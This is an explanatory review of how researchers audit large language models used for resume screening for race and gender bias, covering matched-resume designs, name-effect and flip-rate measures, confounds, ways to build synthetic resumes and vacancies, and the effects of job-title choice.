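# Measuring hiring bias in AI resume screening with synthetic resumes: design choices, job titles and confounds

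## What a matched-resume audit measures

In resume screening, an early stage of hiring, someone compares each application with a job posting, here called the vacancy, and decides which applicants go forward. Employers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) for this work. These programs learn from very large collections of text and can then read a resume and write an assessment of it. Because that text also contains associations between names and groups of people, the name on a resume might change the assessment. Researchers usually test for this with a correspondence audit, or audit for short. They submit applications that match in qualifications but differ in a signal of race, gender or another trait, most often the name, and compare the decisions.

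### Two experiments on human employers

*The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces hiring audits to the mid-twentieth century, when researchers sent actors to apply for jobs in person. Researchers later mailed applications, and then submitted them online. Paper applications solved several problems with using actors. Two actors never match in everything an employer might notice. They also know what the study is testing, so they may unintentionally act in ways that confirm it. And actors cost so much that a study can afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can distort the result.

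The best-known paper audit is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 invented resumes in response to more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. Most ads got four resumes, two with stronger credentials and two with weaker ones. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one resume a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. They then counted callbacks, meaning phone calls or emails inviting the applicant to an interview. Resumes with White names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with Black names 6.45 percent, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a White name raised the callback rate about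 as much as eight extra years of experience.

The researchers sent each employer four different resumes, varying the fonts and layouts to make them look less alike, so no employer judged the same resume under two names. They assigned the names at random, so any given resume went out sometimes under a White name and sometimes under a Black one, and over thousands of applications the good and bad resumes were split about equally between the two groups. This makes the average comparison between the groups sound, but it is little help in judging a single employer, since one who called only Emily may have preferred her work history. Employers favored the White names in 8.4 percent of the ads and the Black names in 3.5 percent, and some of both must be due to chance.

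In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) set out to measure discrimination at individual companies, which takes many more applications. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms, sampling up to 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. They normally sent each job eight applications, in pairs of one Black and one White name, and waited a day or two between pairs to lower the risk of detection. They randomized age, schooling, work history and other details independently of the name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the White-named applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones. Their headline estimate of the gap is 2.1 percentage points.

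That gap is fairly close to the earlier study's 3.2 percentage points, but it is much smaller in relative terms (9 percent against 50 percent), largely because these employers contacted a far larger share of applicants from every group. Anyone comparing audits has to check whether each figure is in percentage points or relative terms.

The racial gap also varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was about zero, but the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points because some firms favored men and others favored women.

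### What changes when the screener is a model

The screener is whatever judges the resume. When the screener is a language model, a researcher can submit the same resume under every name on the list. Nothing carries over from one request to the next unless the researcher includes it, so the model can assess a resume as Emily's and then as Lakisha's without detecting the repetition. An employer who received the same resume under eight names would notice the duplication, which would ruin the experiment.

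A model audit starts from a base resume with no name or other demographic signal. From it, the audit produces a matched group, which is all the versions of that resume for one vacancy, identical except for the signal. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of eight, with one name for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic categories (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). The study collected nearly a million outputs from four models, using about a thousand resumes and several vacancies.

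Besides allowing more applications, a model audit lets the researcher see the output for each resume under every name, so differences between resumes drop out of the comparison. Bertrand and Mullainathan could only compare average outcomes between groups of applications. The remaining noise in a model audit comes from the model, which can give different answers to exactly the same input, name included. The size of that variation is the noise floor, and Armstrong and colleagues ran every version of every resume 50 times for this reason.

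### The name effect as a formula

The quantity these audits estimate is the name effect, the change in the screener's output that comes from changing only the name. Write *Y* for the output, *r* for a base resume and *v* for a vacancy. For two groups of names, A and B:

$$\text{Name effect}(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(r,v)}\Big[\,\bar{Y}_A(r,v)-\bar{Y}_B(r,v)\,\Big]$$

Here $\bar{Y}_A(r,v)$ is the average output for resume *r* and vacancy *v* across the names in group A, and *N* is the number of resume–vacancy combinations. If the output is a decision, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, multiplying the result by 100 gives the gap in percentage points.

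In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, identical except for a White or a Black name, and asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both members of the pair the same answer in all but 1,396 cases. It said yes to only the White name in 953 of those cases and to only the Black name in 443. The name effect is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names. Gao and colleagues note that this exceeds the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points, citing Kline, Rose and Walters. But that study's abstract gives 2.1 points, which would make the two gaps almost equal. Newer models in the same audit showed either no clear gap or a gap in favor of Black names.

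The same counts also give the flip rate, the share of pairs in which changing the name changes the decision. Here it is 1,396 / 24,024, or 5.8 percent. A screener that favors the White name in 10 percent of pairs and the Black name in another 10 percent has a flip rate of 20 percent but a name effect of zero. Nghiem and colleagues call this pattern symmetric instability, as opposed to directional bias, and warn that audits which compare only group averages will miss it. The gender results of Kline and colleagues show a similar problem in human hiring, but across firms rather than single decisions.

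A finding of no difference can also be uninformative, because a screener that rejects everyone treats all names alike. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, 83 percent of the ads produced no callback for anyone, and Bertrand and Mullainathan had to count all of these as equal treatment. It therefore helps to check first that the screener responds to qualifications. Armstrong and colleagues did so before their main audit by submitting a teacher's resume for a software job and a software resume for a teaching job, and the scores fell as expected.

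### Kinds of screener

The meaning of *Y* depends on the model's task. Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no screener is the closest copy of the field experiments because the model is told to act as a hiring manager and give a one-word answer.

Other audits have the model score each resume. Armstrong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate ten resumes, one per occupation, from 1 to 100 under 32 different names. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used a scale from 1 to 5 on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, rewriting each one to fit eight combinations of race and gender. Scores can show shifts too small to turn a yes into a no. Whether such a shift matters depends on the employer's cutoff. An applicant whose score drops from 84 to 82 loses the interview if the cutoff is 83, but not if it is 70.

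In a ranking test, the model is given several resumes at once and puts them in order. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports that when Bloomberg reporters tested OpenAI's models this way, Black women were the top candidates for software engineering roles in only 11 percent of tests. The name effect in a ranking test is the difference in how often each group comes first. Because the names appear together in a single ranking, one applicant can move up only if another moves down.

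Wilson and Caliskan audited a kind of screener that outputs only a similarity score. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The screener measures how well a resume fits a job description by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with values closer to 1 indicating a better match. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 resumes, compared them with 571 job descriptions, selected the most similar 10 percent for each description, and tested whether the groups of names appeared equally often among the selected resumes.

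That test describes the make-up of the shortlist but does not directly show what happens to a particular resume when its name changes. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and proposes a measure called exclusion, which is the share of resumes in the top *n* for a vacancy that fall out of the top *n* when their names are changed. Exclusion is in effect a flip rate for shortlists, though it counts only the resumes that drop out.

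Finally, the model may write a summary for a recruiter, who makes the decision. In the audit by Nghiem and colleagues, each summary has three sentences restating the applicant's experience and one assessing their fit with the job. Researchers can't average text, so they must first turn it into numbers. Seshadri and colleagues measured reading ease, reading time, positive or negative tone, subjectivity and the regard shown for the applicant, and had HR staff compare summaries to check that such differences matter to a human reader. The choice of measures limits what the audit can find, because two summaries of equal length and warmth can still leave a recruiter with different impressions.

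### Confounds and validity

A confound is a difference between the groups, other than the demographic signal, that could produce the gap by itself. Suppose a researcher asks a language model to write one resume for Emily and a matching one for Lakisha, and Lakisha's has a thinner work history. A screener that marks Lakisha down may be reacting to the work history. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out this danger in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* and split the writing into two steps. They first generate a neutral base resume, then add the demographic signal under instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. Any feature that is identical across a matched group of resumes cannot confound comparisons within that group.

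Internal validity is the degree to which a study supports the claim that the name alone caused the gap. Nghiem and colleagues argue for synthetic resumes on this ground, since real ones differ in education, career path and writing style. The argument is much weaker when each real resume appears under every name, as in the Texas audit, than when different names appear on different people's resumes. Even in the Texas design, leftover clues can distort the result, such as a mention of being a mother in an application that now carries a man's name. Gaebler and colleagues removed such details by hand and with software.

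Seshadri and colleagues doubt that yes-or-no tests have much external validity (the degree to which a result holds outside the study), because companies do not generally use the models that way. After interviewing several firms, they modeled hiring as a pipeline in which similarity search picks a shortlist and a language model then summarizes the shortlisted resumes. A screener could pass a yes-or-no audit and still drop people at the search stage.

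### What the name effect leaves out

The formula holds everything except the name fixed, but real applicants also differ in other ways. Wilson and Caliskan note that schools, places and word choice can also signal a group. They cite earlier work in which women's resumes more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered," while men's more often used "repaired" and "competed," and these differences correlated with who got hired.

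Gaebler and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical screener that deletes names and pronouns before reading a resume. Its name effect is exactly zero, but it can still penalize people for their group if the rest of the file reveals it. In their Texas applications, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately after names and pronouns were removed. Redaction also barely changed the adverse impact, meaning the differences in selection rates among the real applicants. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports a similar result for cultural background, which models recovered from the prose alone at an overall rate of 0.757 across 620 resumes that held the listed languages constant.

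A matched-resume audit tests something narrower than counterfactual fairness, a definition from machine learning under which a decision must stay the same if the applicant had belonged to another group. Yashwant and colleagues write that audits map "almost directly" onto this definition, but it holds fixed only what group membership does not influence. A person who had grown up as a member of another group might have gone to a different school, lived elsewhere and held other jobs, whereas an audit keeps all of that the same and changes only the name. Its results also apply only to the resumes and vacancies in the sample. Kline and colleagues add that even a field audit can miss bias that appears later in the hiring process, or among applicants more or less qualified than the invented ones.

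## Building resumes and choosing vacancies for many occupations

An audit of many occupations needs a believable base resume and a matching vacancy for each one. Researchers mainly get these resumes by redacting real applications, combining ready-made parts at random, having a language model write them, or assembling entries from an occupational database.

The choice of resumes matters even though a matched group holds the resume fixed. The resumes determine which occupations the result covers, and a name may affect screening differently on a strange resume than on an ordinary one. Some methods also rewrite the text for each version, so the versions no longer match exactly.

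### Four ways to get a base resume

Real applications take a lot of work to prepare. For the Texas audit, Gaebler and colleagues obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a resume and a video interview. They removed names, pronouns and family details, and replaced each college with one of three large Texas universities of similar rank, picked at random, because a women's college or a historically Black college could contradict the new name. They also deleted the locations of jobs that applicants had held while studying, since these might not fit the new college.

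The audit's advantage is that it uses real careers, described in the applicants' own words. Those words still contain clues to race and gender after redaction. In their supplement to *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, a later version of the study, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues give a past job or a dialect as examples. Such clues may weaken the signal from the new name. The bigger limitation is that all 801 applications are for one kind of job in one school district. However, when the researchers replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia, GPT-3.5's ratings showed similar disparities.

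Real resumes for many occupations are harder to find. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) took theirs from a proprietary dataset of resumes and job descriptions, labelled to show which ones match. They sorted the job descriptions into 40 occupational groups and sampled ten resume–job pairs from each, five matching and five not. Twelve models then rated 80 versions of every pair from 1 to 10, producing 384,000 scores.

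The labels let the researchers check whether each model could recognize a suitable candidate. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the older LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 scored around 0.5, while GPT-4o scored about 0.9. LLaMA-1 also showed gender bias in around 60 percent of the occupations and racial bias in around 80 percent. The later LLaMA models and the GPT series showed almost no gender or racial bias. Bias related to the applicant's college persisted in later models, rising from 20 percent of occupations with LLaMA-3 to 40 percent with LLaMA-3.1.

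Two features of the design make these results harder to interpret. First, Iso and colleagues swapped in Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges, so prestige changed along with the demographic association. Gaebler and colleagues avoided this by using three similar universities. Second, Iso and colleagues used a regression that sets small effects to exactly zero. With only ten resume–job pairs per occupation, a zero means only that any effect was too small for the regression to retain, not that there was none.

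Combining resume details at random comes from field experiments such as that of Kline and colleagues, and at least one large audit of language models has used much the same method. Because the details vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the screener's decision. But independent draws can combine details that don't fit together in one career. This will happen more often as an audit covers more occupations, unless the researcher prepares a separate set of details for each occupation.

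A language model avoids that problem because it can write a coherent resume for any vacancy, with whatever qualifications the researcher asks for. For *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), GPT-5.6 wrote 14 baseline resumes containing only the qualifications that each vacancy required. The researchers then varied three required and three preferred qualifications to get 210 resumes in all. A model doesn't always follow instructions, so they asked 15 domain experts whether the resumes suited their roles. The average agreement score was 81 percent, which is decent, but experts still disagreed with the design in a fair number of cases.

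The last source is an occupational database, usually O*NET, which the US Department of Labor maintains. It lists typical tasks, skills and job titles for each occupation. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, used it to build 102 candidate profiles in 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates in each. A database covers many occupations consistently, and the researcher knows where every sentence came from. However, it has no information about how real people move between jobs or what they achieved.

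### From career histories to resumes

Nghiem and colleagues dealt with the first of those gaps by combining O*NET with OpenResume, a dataset of about 3,000 synthetic candidates based on anonymized real resumes. Each record lists a sequence of jobs and the months spent in each, but not what the person did there. The researchers arranged the jobs from newest to oldest, counting back from January 1, 2025.

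OpenResume labels its jobs with codes from ESCO, the European classification of occupations, whereas O*NET uses American codes. Converting one to the other requires a crosswalk, a table that pairs each code with its nearest equivalents in the other list. Nghiem and colleagues looked first for a direct match, preferring exact matches to narrower, broader or close ones. Where they found none, they went through a chain of intermediate classifications. They matched 77 percent of the ESCO titles this way. They kept a career only if every job in it had a match, which left 2,413 careers.

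To fill in the jobs, the researchers then gave every occupation code one fixed job title and a pool of task statements copied word for word from O*NET. They had sorted these tasks into four categories: analytical, managerial, operational or technical, and social. Each job on a resume received four tasks, one from each category. In their sample resume, a software developer analyzes user needs, coordinates the installation of a system, confers with project managers and monitors equipment. The applicant has a bachelor's degree, like everyone else in the dataset, and the resume doesn't name a school or an employer.

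The researchers drew the tasks five times, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the outcome of a random draw so that others can repeat it), to produce five cohorts of resumes. A career has the same jobs and dates in every cohort but different tasks, so the findings don't depend on one particular set of sentences. Finally, they dropped careers with fewer than two jobs and those for which O*NET had too few tasks.

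This left 1,073 careers covering 232 job titles, and 883 of the careers appear in all five cohorts. The cohorts contain between 992 and 1,052 resumes each, or 5,118 in total. Each resume went with three vacancies, under eight names, to four models, and each model processed every combination twice:

$$5{,}118 \times 3 \times 8 \times 4 \times 2 = 982{,}656$$

That is how the study gets its "nearly one million" summaries. They are based on about a thousand independent careers, and the number of careers matters more for judging how widely the results apply.

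### Matching resumes to vacancies

To find vacancies, Nghiem and colleagues searched Indeed, LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter for the most recent job title on each resume. They limited the search to US postings from the previous 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and discarded duplicates and postings without a section on key duties.

A job board search returns many loosely related postings, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate from 0 to 10 how similar each posting's job title was to the one on the resume in meaning, seniority and field. In the prompt's examples, "Data Scientist" and "Data Analytics Scientist" get a 9, and "Software Engineer" and "QA Engineer" get a 5. The researchers dropped postings that scored below 6. The prompt didn't include the job duties, so a posting with a similar title but unusual duties could pass.

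The researchers then checked the remaining postings by hand, but the paper describes this step in two ways. According to the main text, they kept the three best postings for each resume and reviewed them. According to the appendix, they kept the five best for each occupation code, judged independently whether each was relevant to the occupation's title and description, and then picked three. The appendix version is stricter because people both compared the content and chose among the candidates. In both versions, the final vacancy contains only a title and a list of duties. The researchers removed the salary, benefits and company, which could have introduced further differences.

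GPT-4o-mini is also one of the four models in the audit, and it later scored applicants in a simulated hiring decision. It was given only job titles when it helped choose the vacancies, so its choices can't favor particular names. But they could affect the comparison between models. In most of the study's tests, pairings with higher filter scores had fewer large name-related changes in their assessments. If GPT-4o-mini selected pairings that are especially easy for it to assess, its own summaries would look steadier than those of the other models, and they were in fact the steadiest of the four. The manual review probably limits this problem, but a filter model from outside the audit would have avoided it.

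### Resumes with a known order of merit

Researchers can also start from the vacancy and write resumes to fit it. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* to test whether the screener picks the better candidate, which name audits usually don't test. Researchers can rarely test this with real applications, because nobody knows for certain which candidate was better. Public resumes have the further drawback that a model may have seen them in training.

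The researchers collected 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles from the recruiting site Greenhouse and had language models split each one into required and preferred qualifications. A base resume meets exactly the required ones. Removing one, two or three of these makes a weaker resume, and adding one, two or three preferred qualifications makes a stronger one. If $Q(c)$ is the set of job-relevant qualifications on resume $c$, the rule is

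$$Q(c) \supset Q(c') \;\Rightarrow\; c \text{ is better than } c', \qquad Q(c) = Q(c') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{they are equal.}$$

The rule doesn't rank two candidates when each has something the other lacks, so the test avoids the hardest comparisons recruiters face. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of resumes. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 then compared the resumes in pairs and could decline to choose. Accuracy is the percentage of unequal pairs in which the model picked the better resume. The table gives the accuracy of six of the nine models.

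| Screener | One qualification apart, Claude-written | One apart, Gemini-written | Three apart, Claude-written | Three apart, Gemini-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 90 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 67 | 73 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 59 | 86 | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 50 | 76 | 88 |

The best models almost always detect a difference of three qualifications but fairly often miss a difference of one. For the median model, 93 percent of errors were refusals to choose, so it rarely picked the worse candidate.

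Some of the "errors" are also debatable. In one pair, the requirement was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience." One resume listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models declined to choose. The researchers count this as a failure, but the requirement lets a candidate with enough experience qualify without a degree.

To create pairs of equally qualified candidates, Castleman and colleagues reworded a copy of a base resume and gave the two versions different demographic signals. The right answer is to decline to choose between them. For nurse practitioner jobs, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the Black candidate in 37 percent of the pairs that differed by race and the White candidate in 14 percent, and it declined otherwise. GPT-4o-mini chose the Black candidate in 42 percent and the White candidate in 21 percent. GPT-5 chose each in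 8 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 98 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the option to decline, the models generally selected White men least often, though GPT-5 remained close to even.

The appendix also reports that White software engineers were more likely to be selected than Black ones when models could decline. That claim is doubtful because the selection rates by race for software engineers match the rates by gender to two decimal places for all nine models. One column is almost certainly a copy of the other.

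A model that often declines to choose isn't necessarily fair either. Llama 3.3 70B declined in 96 percent of the equally qualified software pairs, but it also declined in 26 percent of the software pairs in which one candidate was better, so some of its apparent neutrality is just a general tendency to decline.

These pairs are also less controlled than a matched group, because the two resumes differ in wording as well as in the demographic signal. If a model prefers one, the wording may be the reason. Averaging over many pairs solves this only if each demographic group gets the original and the reworded version equally often.

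### Implausible careers and missing occupations

Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that some of their careers may be unrealistic, and argue that comparing matched versions should limit the effect on their results. This holds for the direct effect of an unrealistic career, since it is equally unrealistic under all eight names. But the size of a name effect may depend on the resume. A recruiter will reject an obviously unsuitable applicant whatever the name, and a model may do the same.

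The uniform bachelor's degree is likely to cause problems, because the 232 titles include lawyers, pharmacists and nurse anesthetists, who need more than a bachelor's degree in the United States, as well as bartenders and childcare workers, who don't need one. The four task categories have a similar effect, because every bartender's resume must include a managerial task. Both rules make resumes easier to compare across occupations but less believable individually. It is unknown how much this changes the name effect, but repeating the audit with a suitable degree for each occupation would partly test it.

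Careers can also drop out during construction, and not at random. A career survived the crosswalk only if every job in it had a match, so longer careers had more chances to fail. If each job had an independent 77 percent chance of a match, 59 percent of two-job careers would survive, but only 27 percent of five-job careers. About 80 percent of all careers actually survived, so the unmatched titles must be fairly rare. The later requirement of at least two jobs and a full set of tasks removed more careers than the crosswalk did, cutting the number from 2,413 to 1,073.

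The remaining job titles are not a representative sample of the labor market. The resumes cover 19 of the 23 major groups in the US classification. None are for jobs in construction, farming, building cleaning or the military, while more than thirty titles are for college-level teachers. The rule of one task per category may partly explain this, since an occupation with no managerial or analytical tasks can't satisfy it. Business, management and computing are the most common fields, so an average over all the resumes mostly reflects office and professional work.

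Castleman and colleagues took 25 job titles from Greenhouse, mostly in technology and sales. To see whether their results carried over to other occupations, they added ten vacancies each for nurse practitioners, wind turbine technicians and financial analysts. Average accuracy was 6 percentage points lower for nurse practitioners than for software engineers. Iso and colleagues gave all 40 of their occupational groups equal weight, but ten resume–job pairs are weak evidence about any single group.

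### Writing style and the model that wrote the resume

A resume made of O*NET task statements reads like a job description. All the applicants write in the same voice, and none mentions a result, a budget or an award. Nghiem and colleagues think this probably makes their estimates of bias too low, because real resumes contain stylistic clues that correlate with demographic groups. That's plausible for the total disadvantage a group faces, but less clear for the effect of the name alone. In most of their tests, longer resumes and better-fitting ones showed fewer large name-related changes, so a fuller and more convincing resume might reduce the name's influence.

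Generated resumes also seem to make screening easier. Castleman and colleagues repeated their test with real software engineers' resumes from Reddit, adding or removing qualifications in the same way. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average, mostly because models more often declined to choose.

Style has a large effect on scores even when the facts stay the same. Chen and Xiao produced five versions of each candidate's resume: the original bullet points, a wordier version, a paragraph version, an AI-polished version, and one with errors like those software makes when extracting text from a document. A program checked that the rewrites kept the required facts and added no relevant skills, and 505 of the 510 resumes passed. Six open models then scored each resume separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job.

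The rewriting changed the outcome in 28.5 to 45.6 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, the best model at recognizing stronger candidates, still changed its answer in 29.6 percent. AI polish alone changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in about 40 percent. These figures overstate complete reversals, because Chen and Xiao also count a change from a tie to a narrow lead. Even so, they are far above the 5.8 percent of decisions that changed with the name in Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo. The two studies measure different things on different models, but the contrast suggests that a small difference in wording between two versions of a resume could easily hide a name effect or imitate one.

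Screeners may also favor text from particular models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 human-written resumes from before generative AI became common. Several models rewrote each resume and then judged the results, and most strongly preferred their own version to the human one. The major models scored between 67 and 82 percent on the study's measure of this bias, which adjusts for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written resumes. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

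Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own text over Llama 3.3 70B's by 69 percent and over GPT-4o's by 28 percent, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no regular preference for their own writing over other models'. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports that AI evaluators prefer certain models' writing, independent of candidate quality.

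These effects may be overstated, because a model that can't tell which of two texts is better still has to pick one, and a study may count that guess as favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four well-known studies of self-preference and attributes an average of 89.6 percent of the measured effect to this kind of uncertainty. After correction for it, half of the experiments lost statistical significance, although some evidence of bias remained. Xu and colleagues controlled for content quality, which answers part of the objection but doesn't show how a model behaves when it is unsure.

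The model that wrote the resumes also affected how accurately they were screened. All six screeners in the table of accuracy scores, including Claude Sonnet 4, did at least as well on Gemini's resumes as on Claude's. The largest gap in the study was for GPT-4o-mini, which picked the better of two resumes that differed by two qualifications in 90 percent of the Gemini-written pairs and 74 percent of the Claude-written ones. These scores measure only how easily a screener spots the better candidate in each set, so the gap isn't self-preference. Claude's resumes may make the differences harder to see. An audit that used only one of the two writers would have made the same screener look noticeably more or less accurate, depending on which it used.

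In a name audit, adding the names to a finished text keeps the writer's style from becoming a confound, but the style can still distort comparisons between screeners. If a model gives top scores to resumes it wrote itself, whatever the name, its scores have little room to show a name effect, and it may look fairer than a model that gives the same resumes middling scores. Using two writers, as Castleman and colleagues did, at least makes such a problem visible. Nghiem and colleagues avoided it on the resume side by copying their task statements from O*NET, but the result was resumes that no applicant would have written.

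## Keeping one job title per occupation

A job title is the wording that names a job on a resume or vacancy. O*NET sorts American jobs into 1,016 occupations and lists 56,495 titles for them, or about 56 each. Researchers who audit many occupations therefore have to choose which titles to give their invented applicants. Nghiem and colleagues chose exactly one for each O*NET occupation code. Their design already protects the comparison between names, so this rule matters less for it than one might expect. But with one title per occupation, the results can't show whether a name effect would be the same under another title.

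### Titles within one occupation

Titles for the same occupation can differ in rank. An archived copy of O*NET's *Registered Nurses* page lists Registered Nurse, Staff Nurse and Charge Nurse among its ten titles, and a charge nurse typically supervises the other nurses on a shift. The titles on O*NET's *Chief Sustainability Officers* page range from Sustainability Manager to Sustainability Chief. Titles can also differ in prestige. One of the six titles on O*NET's *Bioinformatics Technicians* page is Research Scientist, which sounds like a different and more senior job.

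A job title can also belong to more than one occupation. O*NET lists Staff Nurse and Charge Nurse under both registered nurses and acute care nurses, which it treats as separate occupations.

Screeners can react to these differences, and a grander title isn't always an advantage. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined the written reasoning of a model deciding whether to recommend applicants for interview. The most harmful sentence for one applicant was "He's a Managing Member and CTO," which lowered the rate of yes answers by 3.4 percentage points. The model took the job to be mid-level. This is a small effect on a single resume, but it suggests the value of a title depends on the vacancy.

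### How Nghiem and colleagues chose the titles

O*NET's official occupation names can look odd on a resume. Nghiem and colleagues give the example "optician—dispensing." They instead used O*NET's *Sample of Reported Titles*, which lists up to ten titles per occupation that workers and occupational experts often give in surveys. They drew one title at random for each occupation code, with equal probability. They then reviewed some of the occupations by hand and picked the title that looked most realistic on a resume while still fitting the occupation. They kept this mapping fixed, so each code has the same title on every resume and in all five cohorts.

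Some codes appear more than once in the published mapping because it shows only the first six digits of each code. O*NET adds two more digits to divide some occupations further. Code 19-1029, for example, has four titles in the mapping, and each has its own entry in O*NET's *Occupational Listings*: Bioinformatics Scientist (19-1029.01), Molecular and Cellular Biologist (.02), Geneticist (.03) and Biologist (.04). Similarly, 29-1141 appears with five nursing titles, one for registered nurses and one for each of four specialties. With all eight digits, each of these occupations has one title.

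Code 13-1021, for buyers of farm products, has two titles, Dairy Specialist and Farm Product Retailer, although O*NET's list doesn't subdivide it. The reason is unclear, but it may just be a misprint.

A more important problem is that some titles don't fit their occupations well. The table compares O*NET's names for five occupations with the titles on the resumes.

| O*NET occupation | Title on the resumes |
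| --- | --- |
| Chief Sustainability Officers | Environment Coordinator |
| Compensation and Benefits Managers | Benefits Coordinator |
| Training and Development Managers | Staff Development Coordinator |
| Environmental Science and Protection Technicians | Environmental Scientist |
| Social Work Teachers, Postsecondary | Sociology Professor |

The first three titles in the table sound much more junior than the occupations. The prompt that Nghiem and colleagues used to filter vacancies ranked seniority in nine tiers, with managers in the fourth and coordinators in the last, alongside assistants. The fourth title is a scientist's title for a technician's occupation. The fifth also appears in the mapping's entry for sociology teachers, so two occupations share it.

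These resumes still list the tasks of the original occupation, so an applicant with the title of coordinator may have a manager's duties. Searching for vacancies by the latest title would also tend to match such applicants with coordinator jobs, though the manual review may have caught some of these cases. The mismatch between title and duties makes the resumes less realistic, but to the same degree for all eight names.

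### What the rule does for a comparison of names

A simple model of the score shows when titles can distort an audit:

$$Y = \alpha_o + \beta_t + \gamma_n + \delta_{tn} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha_o$ is the contribution of the occupation, $\beta_t$ that of the title and $\gamma_n$ that of the name. The interaction between title and name, $\delta_{tn}$, is what a particular name gains or loses under a particular title, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The model leaves out dates, tasks and the vacancy, which are the same for every version in a matched group.

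Suppose names A and B appear on the same resume. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$Y_A - Y_B = (\gamma_A-\gamma_B) + (\delta_{tA}-\delta_{tB}) + (\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B).$$

The occupation and title terms cancel out even if resumes for the same occupation have different titles, because the subtraction takes place within each resume. Nghiem and colleagues put all eight names on every resume, so they didn't need one title per occupation code to keep titles from becoming a confound. Gao and colleagues get the same protection by giving both members of a pair the same employment history, including past job titles.

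Titles become a confound when different names sit on different resumes. Here is an invented example. A screener ignores names completely, but it gives a nurse 80 points with the title Registered Nurse and 74 with the title Staff Nurse. Seven of ten women in the sample have the first title, compared with three of ten men. The average scores are

$$\text{Women: } 0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 74 = 78.2 \qquad \text{Men: } 0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 74 = 75.8$$

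The audit finds a gap of 2.4 points in favor of women, although changing a name would never change a score. The gap is the 6-point difference between the titles multiplied by the 40-percentage-point difference in how often women and men have the higher-scoring title. A comparison of two prompts can produce a misleading gap in the same way if each prompt gets a different mix of applications.

Using one title removes the false gap, since both groups then average 80 or both average 74, depending on the title. Full crossing, in which every name appears with every title equally often, also removes it, since both groups then average 77.

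The 2.4-point difference is wrong only as an estimate of the name effect. If real nurses' titles were split this way, the screener would give women higher scores, and a cutoff between 74 and 80 would produce adverse impact against men. A researcher who uses one title per occupation deliberately leaves this effect of job titles out of the measurement.

For Nghiem and colleagues, the rule mainly helps with comparisons between resumes. Because the titles stay the same, they can't cause a change between the five cohorts. They found that resumes with more jobs were more prone to large name-related changes in all eight tests, and random variation in titles would have added noise to that comparison. In the nursing example, if half the resumes had one title and half had the other, the titles alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 3 points.

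The rule also makes it impossible to separate the effect of an occupation from the effect of its title. If resumes for executive secretaries get different results from resumes for paralegals, the cause could be the occupation or the words "Executive Secretary". The two always appear together, so $\alpha_o$ and $\beta_t$ can only be estimated as one combined number.

### When the name effect depends on the title

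The interaction between name and job title doesn't cancel out. A screener might treat two names alike under one title and differently under another, for instance because one title is more strongly associated with men in its training data.

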